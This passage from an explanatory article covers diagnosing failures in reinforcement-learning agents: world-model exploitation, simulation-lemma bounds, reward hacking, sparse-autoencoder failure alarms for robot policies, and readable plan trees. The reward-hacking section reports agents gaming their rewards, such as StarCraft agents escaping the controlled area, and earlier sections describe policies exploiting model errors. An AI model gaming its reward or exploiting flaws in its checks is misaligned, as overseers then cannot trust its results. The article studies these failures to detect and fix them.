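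In two runs the policy reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Kieto found no measurement inside the model that tracked the collapse. Imagined reward, experience points, deaths and towers, along with the policy's randomness, all had correlations with real wins between −0.37 and 0.29. The cause was fairly clear in the real games, where kills and deaths fell along with wins (correlations of 0.84 and 0.82) because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The training reward penalized deaths, and the model overestimated the experience gained from playing safe, so avoiding fights looked like a good strategy.

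The model had looked accurate on the games in its training data, where it predicted about the right number of tower falls and 71 percent of the falls it predicted happened. On games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as occurred, and only 29 percent of its predictions were right. After 200 steps, its predictions of hero and tower health were worse than assuming that nothing would change. Retraining the model on the policy's latest games, and penalizing the policy for straying from the version that had done best in real games, ended the collapses. The policy then won 70 percent of its games from the favoured starting side but none from the other side, where the supplied opponent also loses every game when it plays against itself.

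### When two models rank policies in opposite order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal definition. Write J_T(π) for the average return of policy π when the world behaves according to model T. Two models T and T′ are *exploitable*, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

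A pair of models is exploitable if they rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose T is a map that shows the closed corridor as open, and T′ is reality. The map gives the short route 60 points and the long route 30, but the short route is actually worth −10 and the long route 30. The order is reversed, so the pair is exploitable. If the map had instead undervalued both routes by 10 points, every forecast would be wrong but the planner would still choose correctly.

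Differences between how the model ranks policies and how they rank in reality are very hard to avoid when the agent can vary its behaviour gradually. Suppose the corridor is open and the robot makes two independent choices. Taking the short corridor gains it 30 points, and taking the faster of two lifts gains it 10. The model assigns the correct value to the lift but 40 points to the corridor. Policy A takes the corridor on 50 percent of trips and the fast lift on 85 percent. Policy B takes the corridor on 60 percent and the fast lift on 50 percent. In reality, A gains 23.5 points on average and B gains 23. In the model, A gains 28.5 and B gains 29. The model therefore ranks B above A, even though it correctly assigns a positive value to both the corridor and the fast lift.

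The general proof is similar. A policy's expected return changes smoothly as its action probabilities change, so at any policy each model has a direction of steepest improvement. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, so the models rank the original and changed policies in opposite order. This can be avoided only if the directions agree at every policy, in which case the models rank all policies identically. The result therefore covers any set of policies that leaves some room to adjust all the probabilities independently, unless one of the models gives every policy the same value. It still holds if the agent is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. For a finite list of policies, the paper finds no general condition that guarantees a safe model.

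The theorem shows that a misranked pair of policies exists, but it doesn't show that a search will end up with the wrong one. In the lift example, taking the corridor and the fast lift every time is the best policy both in the model and in reality, and the misranked pair differs by half a point. In practice, the size of the disagreement matters more, and a second line of theory limits it.

### The simulation lemma and the safe horizon

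The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002, limits how far a model's forecast of a policy's value can be from the truth. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let a reward *t* steps ahead count for γ^*t* of its face value, where γ is a *discount factor* just below 1. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead matter, and it is also the highest value a policy can have. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Let ε_R be the model's largest error about any reward. Let ε_T be its largest error about what happens next, measured by adding up the differences between the true and predicted probabilities. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma as follows, for every policy and starting state, where V is the real value and V̂ the value in the model:

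|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Suppose the model knows the rewards exactly and never puts more than 1 percent of the probability in the wrong place, so that ε_T = 0.02. With an effective horizon of 10, the forecast can be wrong by at most 0.9 out of 10. With an effective horizon of 100, it can be wrong by 99 out of 100, so the guarantee is almost empty. Lobel and Parr show that the usual proof overcounts, because it lets the model misplace more than all of the probability over a long run. Their tighter bound,

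|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

gives 0.83 and 49.7 in the same two cases. No smaller bound is possible from these assumptions, so a model that is 99 percent right at every step can still be wrong about half of a policy's value over a long task.

The lemma holds for every policy, including one that a search picked for its high score, so it limits exploitation of the model's errors. The chosen policy also falls short of the best one by at most twice the bound, because the model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the chosen one, each by up to the bound.

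Validation on recorded data cannot measure ε_T, because ε_T is the worst error in any situation. Other versions of the lemma use an average error instead. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one that uses the average error on the recorded data but adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. That term grows when a search tries unfamiliar actions. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the average error in the situations the policy encounters in the real world, which an engineer can measure only after running the policy there.

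*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses Lobel and Parr's bound to work out when serious misranking is impossible. It ignores pairs of policies unless both models prefer opposite members by more than a margin ε. If δ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any situation, no such pair exists as long as the effective horizon is no longer than the *safe horizon*:

H(ε, δ) = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

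With a margin of 1, the most reward a single step can bring, a model that misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability has a safe horizon of 11 steps. A model a hundred times more accurate extends it only to 101 steps, because the horizon grows roughly with the square root of ε/δ. δ is a maximum, so one bad entry can ruin the guarantee. A map that shows a closed corridor as certainly open misplaces all the probability at that point, which makes δ equal to 1 and the safe horizon 2 steps. The proof also assumes finite numbers of states and actions, which excludes most robots. The result supports planning only a short way ahead and then observing again, as model-predictive control does, but it can't be used to certify a particular learned model.

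### Predicted return against real return

However, an agent that exploits its model gets less than it predicted, and anyone who recorded the prediction and measured the result can see the difference. In VizDoom, the prediction was more than ten times the result. *GroundedDream* (2026) finds that two video world models also overestimate results, especially for weak policies.

Spieler and Behnke (2026) used this comparison to check their own planner, Dream-MPC. It starts from a few action sequences suggested by a trained policy and adjusts each one in the direction that most increases its predicted return, which should be a good way to find a model's errors. Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a motor at the middle joint has to swing a two-part pendulum upright, over ten test episodes from each of three training runs. The differences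 were small, so they concluded that the planner was probably not exploiting errors in its model. They suggest that the short planning horizon helped, and that replanning at every step may have compensated for some errors. The light search may also have helped, since the planner compared only five candidates and adjusted each one once. The check covers a single task, and Spieler and Behnke say that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

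On their harder task, making a simulated dog run, an established planner called TD-MPC2 overestimated its future returns early in training and underestimated them by the end, so the errors are not always in the same direction. In a related agent, they also found a warning sign that can be measured without knowing the real outcome. The agent had five networks estimating the value of each situation, and episodes in which their estimates differed more had much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93 depending on the planning method. Kieto did not measure this kind of disagreement, so the finding that nothing inside the model tracked the collapse may not hold for agents that keep several estimates.

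A shortfall in return also reveals little about where the problem started. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for the video game Pong that scored 21 in the model and 15 in a "real" version where the screen occasionally went black. Only two of the 15 blackouts caused the drop in score, which appeared more than 50 steps later.

One disappointing run also doesn't prove that a model is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's model gives a 20 percent chance that the corridor is closed, and the true figure is 27 percent. The model overestimates the short route's average score by 5 points. But each trip scores either 60 or −10, so it would take about 150 trips to distinguish that gap clearly from chance.

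### When the mark is missing

Comparing a world model's forecast with what happened requires a measured outcome, which is often missing outside games and simulators. A game provides a score at every step. A delivery robot may record only that it reached the office, not that it scraped a wall or made someone step aside. If the model predicted a smooth trip and nobody measured smoothness, that prediction can't be checked.

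An investigator may also have no forecast to compare with the outcome. This is true of Dreamer, and also of the VizDoom controller and Kieto's policy, which both trained in a model and then acted in the real game without planning ahead. The VizDoom controller still read the predictive network's internal state at every step, but it never used the network to play out a move in advance. An investigator would have to run either policy in its imagined game again to see what it had learned to exploit.

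When a model is too pessimistic, its forecasts can still match the outcomes. Suppose the map shows the corridor as closed when it is open. The planner takes the long route, forecasts 30 points and gets 30. The robot earns 30 points less than it could on every trip, but comparing the forecast with the outcome doesn't reveal the loss. Because a planner acts on the options it rates highly, it often discovers its overestimates but rarely its underestimates.

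Some safeguards make this blind spot larger. A common defence against exploitation penalizes actions the model is uncertain about. Chen and colleagues point out that if the same cautious policy also collects the new training data, it avoids the situations where the model most needs correcting. The errors then stay in the model until a gust of wind or a faulty sensor pushes the agent into one of those situations. They propose letting a separate, more exploratory policy take over for short stretches of training to seek out uncertain situations from which the main policy can still recover.

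### Asking people which imagined rollout is realistic

When real outcomes are missing, people can sometimes supply a substitute. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose repairing a model by showing people pairs of imagined rollouts and asking which one is more physically realistic. The method treats the preferred rollout as the one that the model ought to find more probable. If ℓ(σ) is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the events in rollout σ, given the actions, then

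P(σ₀ preferred to σ₁) = logistic(ℓ(σ₀) − ℓ(σ₁)),

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences more likely. RENEW picks starting points for its rollouts where several copies of the model disagree, since a search is most likely to find errors there.

The wording of the question can affect which imagined rollout a person prefers. In the paper's example, one rollout reaches the exit of a maze in 3 steps by passing through a wall, and the other takes 7 steps along the corridors. Someone asked which was more realistic would reject the shortcut, but if asked which did better at the task, they might choose it, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploit.

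In tests on mazes of four sizes, the original models predicted 84 to 88 percent of transitions correctly. After 1,600 comparisons, RENEW had raised this to between 94 and 97 percent, while choosing starting points at random gave 90 to 93 percent. A program made the comparisons instead of people. It knew the true maze and always chose the rollout closer to it. The tests also measured only prediction error, not whether agents did better with the repaired models. Building a model from nothing takes about a million comparisons to match what a model learns from 1,000 recorded transitions.

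Still, RENEW shows that some exploitation can be found without running the agent in the real world, if the error is visible. Most people would notice a robot passing through a wall or a fireball vanishing. They would have more trouble with the delivery robot's fast corner, which looks ordinary unless one knows how well the wheels grip. People can't check a rollout in latent numbers by eye until another network turns it into pictures, and that network can add its own errors.

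### Reward hacking without a world model

Agents with no world model also find loopholes. In *reward hacking*, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want, because the reward is a poor description of the task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples and separates agents that exploit a bad reward from agents that exploit a flaw in their surroundings. In a combat task based on the game StarCraft II, agents raised their reward by exploiting the way shields regenerate. In early versions of the same task, other agents learned to leave the area where the researchers' software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought well. The rewards rose as if training were succeeding, and the researchers found out only when they watched the agents play.

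Dharna and colleagues group the VizDoom case with the StarCraft agents that ran out of bounds, since in both cases the goal was reasonable and the environment was flawed. But the StarCraft environment was a program written by people, so engineers could read it and correct the flaw by changing the boundary rule. The flaw that extinguished fireballs in VizDoom was somewhere in the weights of a neural network.

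The definition of exploitable models has a direct counterpart for rewards, in which two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, though not the reverse. An agent that learns both a model of its surroundings and a predictor of its reward can suffer from both problems at once. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) separates the resulting error in return into a part from the model and a part from the reward predictor, and notes that optimizing hard against a learned reward produces systematic errors that do not average out. Kieto's collapse seems to have involved both the reward and the model. Removing the penalty for dying, which is a change to the reward, delayed the collapse by about ten updates, but the model's excessive reward for safe play also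 contributed.

Reward hacking is in one respect harder to detect than model exploitation, because the agent's predictions can match its results. Suppose the delivery robot gets its 100 points when the parcel leaves its tray, and it learns to tip parcels out in the corridor. A planner would forecast 100 points and receive 100 points, since the forecast and the score use the same faulty reward. The failure appears only when someone checks where the parcel is. A reactive policy trained on the same reward could learn the same trick, so removing the world model would eliminate the model's errors but would not prevent reward hacking. If the planner's model predicts where parcels end up, its log would at least contain a forecast of a parcel on the corridor floor, which someone reading the log could notice.

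## The view that policies without an explicit model can be diagnosed too

A reactive policy makes no predictions, so a search has no bad ones to exploit. It also has no map to go out of date and no route scores to get wrong. With fewer parts, it should have fewer places for a fault. The benefit is limited, though, because the delivery robot's single network still has to recognize the barrier and choose a direction, and it can fail at either. The stronger arguments for reactive policies concern what an investigator can do with the network after it fails.

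### Replaying a failure from one input

If the delivery robot's network has no memory, each command depends only on the current image, range-finder readings and destination. An investigator who saved that input can reproduce the failure at a desk, then edit the image, for instance by recolouring the barrier or moving it a metre, to see which change makes the robot stop. The planner's command also depends on its map and position estimate, which it built from all its sensor readings since it started. To reproduce the planner's mistake, the investigator needs either a saved copy of the map and position estimate or a full record of those readings.

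The advantage disappears if the planner saves its state at every decision, which takes little space if the state is a legible map. Many current reactive policies also need more than one saved input. If a policy outputs movements in chunks, the investigator has to find the input from the start of the chunk. Other policies choose partly at random, so an exact replay would also need the original random numbers. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection in VLA policies, tests methods that draw ten actions from the same input and measure how much they differ. Some networks carry a memory from step to step, so the investigator needs their history, as with a planner.

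### Testing one layer at a time

Brooks's layer-by-layer testing gives another reason to expect robots without a central model to be easier to debug. He got the lowest layer of behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles, working on a real robot before adding the next, such as wandering around. If the robot then misbehaved, the fault was probably in the new layer or in its interaction with the layers below, so the engineer had only a small area to search.

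VLA policies don't divide into separate behaviours like this. The layers of a neural network are stages of one calculation, and training usually adjusts many of them together. No layer of OpenVLA avoids obstacles by itself, so an engineer can't get that behaviour working first and build on it. Because nobody divided the network by function, an investigator has to look for meaningful parts inside it.

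### Finding readable features in a network

Some VLA policies write out their reasoning before they act, but the action may not follow from that reasoning, so researchers also examine the network's *activations*. These are the numbers each layer computes as the network turns an image into an action, often thousands for every patch of the image. A single activation is rarely interpretable, because the network represents more quantities than it has activations and spreads each quantity across many of them.

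A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of directions u₁, u₂, … and rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few of them:

*x* ≈ *b* + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + α_m u_m

Training minimizes the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the α's, which pushes most of them to zero. Each direction is called a *feature*, and its α measures how strongly it is active. Ideally, a feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as "the gripper is about to close".

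*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) builds a diagnostic method called MIND on this idea. For OpenVLA, MIND turns a layer's 4,096 activations into 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active at once. On one set of tasks, the features leave about a fifth of the variation in the activations unexplained, so a fault could also lie in the unexplained part.

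MIND then names the features from a list of concepts that Ahmed and colleagues fix in advance. Some concepts describe the state of the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe decisions, such as "gripper closing next". In simulation, the simulator labels every frame with the concepts that are true of it. A feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true at least 90 percent of the times the feature is active, and the feature is active at least 5 percent of the times the concept is true. The name must also pass this test on episodes that weren't used to choose it. On OpenVLA, no individual neurons, random directions, or features from an untrained copy of the policy got a name under this rule.

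A feature could still accompany an action without influencing it, so Ahmed and colleagues also tested decision features by *steering*. They held one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the policy controlled a simulated arm. On OpenVLA, for 12 of 14 motion concepts, this increased the share of steps that moved the arm in the named direction from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent. Steering with other features or random directions increased it by no more than 8 percentage points.

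The same test had the opposite of the expected effect on π0.5, a VLA policy from the company Physical Intelligence. Keeping the feature named for movement in one direction switched on cut the share of steps in that direction from 36 percent to 6 percent. Classifiers trained directly on labelled decisions also pointed the wrong way, so Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. An investigator who tried to repair the policy by strengthening the feature named for the desired movement would have made it worse.

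Finally, MIND raises an alarm and explains it. For each named feature, it records whether the feature is active, how often it was active over three recent periods, and how often it switched on and off. If z_j are these numbers and w_j are weights learned from successful and failed episodes, the alarm score *s* differs from the average score of a successful frame, s̄, by

*s* − s̄ = Σ w_j (z_j − z̄_j),

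where z̄_j is the usual value of z_j in a successful episode. Adding up the terms for all features with the same name gives that concept's contribution to the alarm. A language model then writes a short note from the record and the largest contributions.

### Closing too early or misjudging the distance

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that has to pick up a black bowl. The gripper closes short of the bowl, and someone watching can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If it misjudged the position, the feature for "gripper near bowl" should be active even though the gripper isn't near. If the feature for closing is active and the one for "gripper near bowl" is not, MIND reports an early decision to close. Someone reading the delivery robot's reactive log could not similarly tell whether the robot had failed to detect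 the barrier or had detected it and driven on.

In one recorded OpenVLA attempt at this task, the alarm went off 32 steps after the attempt went wrong, by the simulator's estimate. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30 percent of the evidence, and another 32 percent came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but were inactive here. No feature for a grasped bowl was ever active, and according to the note, the policy had "decided to close the gripper five times".

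The explanation relies heavily on inactive features, which are weak evidence under MIND's naming rule. A feature can be named "gripper near bowl" and still be inactive in up to 95 percent of the cases where the gripper is near the bowl. Several features can share a name, which helps, but their inactivity does not prove that the policy lacked the information. Ahmed and colleagues also steered only decision features, so nobody has shown that the policy acts on the feature for being near the bowl. The contributions explain only the alarm, so a concept can contribute a lot because it usually accompanies failure, even if it did not cause this one.

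### Good alarms, poor categories

Researchers often score alarms by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect alarm scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Ahmed and colleagues compared an alarm that uses MIND's named features with a similar one that reads the raw activations. They also checked the type of failure given in the notes against the simulator or, on the physical robot, against automatic labels.

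| Policy and tasks | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, named features | Correct failure type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated, "Spatial" tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 of 19 |
| OpenVLA, simulated, "Object" tasks | 0.91 | 0.89 | 9 of 14 |
| OpenVLA, simulated, "Goal" tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 | 4 of 15 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 | – |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 | – |
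| π0.5, simulated, four tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 | 33 percent |
| π0.5, physical robot, pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 | 0.70 | 3 of 8 |
| π0.5, physical robot, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 4 of 10 |

Limiting the alarm to named features reduced detection little or not at all. On simulated π0.5, the AUROC scores with and without this limit were statistically tied, but the limited alarm caught 99 percent of failures, compared with 95 percent for the unrestricted one, and raised half as many false alarms. However, Ahmed and colleagues got that result with a tree-based scorer, and only the linear score can be split exactly into contributions from each feature.

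The LingBot-VLA scores are low partly because both alarms used only the opening frames, while most pot-lifting failures happened later. On the physical robot, the main alarms were not clearly better than chance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14 percent of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with about 65 percent for OpenVLA. The best of several variants detected 8 of the 11 stove failures, with one false alarm in eight successful attempts.

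The results in the last column are much worse. For simulated π0.5, the stated type of failure matched the simulator's in only 33 percent of detected failures. A fixed rule applied to the same record matched in 36 percent, so the language model was not the main problem. On OpenVLA, 85 to 89 percent of the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and motion matched the record, but the record often lacked the concepts needed to tell one type of failure from another. On the cup task, the notes also described only one or two of the eight successful attempts as normal.

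The simulator can check whether the robot ever grasped the bowl, but not whether the policy "decided too soon". The early-closing diagnosis is therefore harder to verify than the failure types in the table, and MIND usually got those wrong. The diagnosis is better treated as a hypothesis for an engineer to test, perhaps by moving the bowl and replaying the input.

The alarm also works better with a record of recent activity. When Ahmed and colleagues kept only what was active at each moment, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on the Object tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79 on the Goal tasks. A single input is often not enough to recognize that an attempt is failing, even though it may be enough to reproduce one command.

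Failures can be detected without naming the features involved. *SAFE* trains a small network to turn a VLA policy's last-layer activations into one failure score. On simulated tasks left out of training, the network reached an average AUROC of 0.78, against 0.74 for the best alternative. In one policy, failing attempts at different tasks fell into the same region of activation space, and one attempt entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. So a reactive policy can contain fairly general information about whether it is failing. But a single score can't locate the fault. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gets closer to a cause by finding features associated with one kind of failure, in which the policy hallucinates the state of the scene.

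### Features that memorize episodes

Most features may be too narrow in meaning to help diagnose a new failure. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on OpenVLA and π0.5 and judged 95 of 120 sampled features interpretable. But a feature can be interpretable because it responds to one kitchen scene in one demonstration. A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples classed 99.6 percent of OpenVLA's features as memorized. For π0.5, the figure was 97 percent after training on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 130 tasks, and 89 percent after training on DROID, a more varied set of real-robot recordings with 1,545 tasks.

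Some of the remaining features were informative. One was active when the gripper lined up above an object. When Swann and colleagues strengthened it, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. But many features with a clear meaning had weak or unpredictable effects when the researchers used them to steer the robot.

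Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorized features comes from Swann and colleagues' method, which averaged the activations from each camera frame into one vector. MIND keeps every position separate. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cites another finding that processing positions separately is essential to preserve a policy's actions, though it also warns against assuming that the features will separate cleanly. MIND's results are mixed. On simulated π0.5 its alarm uses 4,425 named features, but on OpenVLA fewer than 60 of the 16,384 features kept their names at unseen starting positions on any set of tasks. Those counts don't measure memorization directly, because a general feature gets no name if its meaning isn't on MIND's list.

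Memorized features could help diagnose one kind of failure. If a robot reaches for an empty spot while a feature tied to a single training episode is active, the policy may be repeating a demonstration. Swann and colleagues suggest monitoring for this but have not tested such a monitor.

Researchers can use the same tools on agents that do predict. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, trained sparse autoencoders on three VLA policies and four WAMs. They found the clearest features about the future in WAMs that generate the next scene before choosing an action, and more tangled ones in WAMs that generate both together. Reading activations therefore narrows the gap for reactive policies but doesn't give them an advantage, because an investigator with a WAM may have both the activations and a forecast.

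### Planning inside a network with no explicit model

The distinction between the two kinds of agent is also less clear than it seems, because a network trained without a world model can learn to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

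Bush and colleagues guessed that, for each square of the board, the agent might represent the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict these directions from the agent's activations. These probes far outperformed similar ones given only the board. When drawn as arrows, the activation probes' outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some games, the agent appeared to form a route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. The decoded plan also improved while the researchers made the agent wait for five moves.

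To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built 200 levels in which it could reach the boxes by a short or a long route. They then altered its activations to mark the short route as unused and point the agent towards the long one. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for changes based on random probes. A similar test on the routes for the boxes worked 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent for random probes.

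If this agent trapped a box, an investigator could decode its plan from before the bad push and see whether the push was already part of it, which is close to having a planner's log. But the researchers had to know which concepts to look for, and the agent's activations happened to line up with the squares of the board. A warehouse has no such grid of ready-made concepts. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in another network and another game, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Their main agent carries memory between moves, so it lacks the advantage of replay from a single input.

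### When competence implies a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that some agents must have learned a predictive model, whatever their design. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
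- The agent observes the full state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- The agent can pursue sequences of up to *n* subgoals, where *n* is greater than 1, and either-or choices between such sequences. On every such goal, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent.

Let *P* be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ with

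|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose an investigator wants to know what probability of a lift arriving promptly is implicit in the delivery robot's policy. The robot must call the lift ten times, and it can aim either for the lift to come promptly at most six times or for it to come promptly more than six times. A competent robot picks the likelier goal, and its first action shows which it picked. The investigator can repeat this with other numbers in place of six, find where the choice switches, and work out the probability without examining the network's internals.

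Suppose the lift comes promptly 80 percent of the time, the agent handles sequences of up to 101 subgoals, and it succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best agent. The estimate is then within 6 percentage points of the true probability. For an event with a true probability of 1 percent, the error can be 1.5 points, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. Rare events cause many failures, and the theorem's error bound is largest for them relative to their probability.

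Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results can choose perfectly without revealing any of the probabilities. In small simulated environments with 20 states and five actions, however, their method recovered accurate models on average even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to agents that don't observe everything. The second extension brings the theorem closer to covering robots, which can't see all of their surroundings.

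The theorem is of limited use for diagnosis. It shows that a competent policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the policy uses one. The reconstructed model also approximates the true behaviour of the environment, while an investigator wants to know what the agent got wrong. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers the agent's own model, but it assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. If the delivery robot drove into the barrier because it chose badly despite correct predictions, the method could wrongly attribute the crash to the predictions. Most robots also don't accept either-or goals about lifts, let alone pursue them competently.

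An explicit model is easier to examine. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) gave a Dreamer agent a second model that runs backwards in time. When the agent did something unexpected, this model generated a picture of how the surroundings would have had to look for the agent to act as the user wanted. They could train it on the same recorded experience as the agent's world model, in reverse order. With an implicit model, an investigator first has to find where the network represents the state and the action, as Bush and colleagues did square by square.

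## Whether people can find faults by reading an agent's plans

A planner's log helps only if people can find the mistakes in it, and the log may hold thousands of predictions for every decision. Researchers at Oregon State University tested whether people could do this in a series of studies on a game-playing agent whose plans consist entirely of readable states. People found real errors, including some that the agent's developers had not known about. But they missed most of the known errors in the one study that measured this.

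### A search tree made of readable states

The agent plays Tug-of-War, a two-player game that the researchers built with the StarCraft II engine. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base at their end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, both players pick a lane and spend money there on buildings that produce soldiers, which march and fight without further orders. The three types of soldier (marines, banelings and immortals) beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

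*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent's three learned parts. A transition model predicts the state of the game one round ahead from the current state and both players' purchases. An action ranker picks out promising purchases from what can be tens of thousands of options. A value function estimates the probability of winning from a given state. Each state is a list of quantities a person can understand, such as the health of each base and the number of marines in each quarter of a lane.

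At each decision, the agent takes its own 20 best-ranked purchases and the enemy's 10 best, and predicts the result of every pair. It repeats this from each predicted state with five of its own purchases and three of the enemy's, which gives up to 3,000 possible futures, one minute ahead. The value function scores these futures, and a *minimax* search works backwards from the scores, rating each purchase by the enemy's most damaging reply. A purchase that gives a 90 percent chance of winning against one reply and 40 percent against another is rated at 40 percent.

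Minimax is a fixed calculation with no learned parts. Lam and colleagues argue that if the agent's learned parts were perfect, it would play perfectly, so any bad move must come from an error in one of them. An investigator can therefore check predictions one at a time instead of following 3,000 futures at once.

This argument is nearly right for Tug-of-War. Both players choose their purchases at the same time, but the search treats the enemy as responding after seeing the agent's purchase, so the agent could play too cautiously even with perfect predictions. The transition model also predicts a single result for battles that partly depend on chance, and more training would not change that.

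### Five insiders and 13 lost games

In the 2021 case study, three of the system's main developers and two of the agent's designers spent about four hours looking for errors in the trees. They chose 13 games that the agent had lost. Early rounds told them little, because almost every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. They had more success just before a sudden drop in that estimate, and at decisions where the estimate varied widely between purchases. They found several kinds of error:

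- A badly damaged base regained health, which the rules of the game don't allow.
- Enemy immortals appeared although the enemy had no building that could produce them.
- In two futures where both players built only in the top lane, the agent predicted different numbers of marines in the bottom lane.
- The agent predicted the destruction of its own base, then continued the game for another round and gave itself a chance of winning.
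- Two almost identical futures had opposite forecasts, with the agent winning in the top lane in one and in the bottom lane in the other.

The first three are errors in the transition model, and the last is an error in the value function. Lam and colleagues list the fourth under the value function too, but they note that the code that builds the tree could also be at fault, because it should have stopped when the base fell. So even with every step recorded, five people who knew the system could not assign this error to one component with certainty.

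The team then wrote a script to look for rising base health elsewhere. It found the error shortly before the end of four of six lost games. The team suspected that the agent had too little experience with weak bases, because it was usually winning by late in training. They did not retrain the agent to test this explanation.

### Rules that catch impossible predictions

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) turned the script into a general method by adapting CHECKLIST, a way of testing language software. A user writes a rule describing something that should never happen, and a program searches the stored trees for it. There are three kinds of rule:

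| Kind of rule | What it examines | Example of a violation | Violations in one lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | One predicted state | The agent has immortals in the top lane but no building there to produce them | 663 |
| Transition | A state and the one predicted to follow it | The enemy's top base gains more than 5 points of health | 26,540 |
| Symmetry | A prediction and its mirror image | Swapping the lanes does not swap the predicted soldiers | – |

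The program checks the rule that base health cannot increase by subtracting the base's health before each predicted step from its health after the step, and it reports any difference above 5. A full-strength base has 2,000 points, so this threshold ignores only tiny errors. The game in the table had 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions. About a quarter of those transitions broke the rule for the enemy's top base, and 2,403 broke it for the agent's own top base. Symmetry rules take more work to check because the mirrored situation never occurred in the game, so the program has to create a swapped copy of each state and run the transition model on it.

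These rules also cover actions the agent rejected, so they can catch some of the overly pessimistic predictions that comparing forecasts with outcomes misses. If the agent passes up a good attack because it wrongly predicts that the enemy's base will heal, that prediction still breaks the rule. But the rules catch only predictions that are impossible or very suspicious. If the agent predicts that ten marines will survive a battle that only two would survive, no rule about base health or missing buildings will reveal the error.

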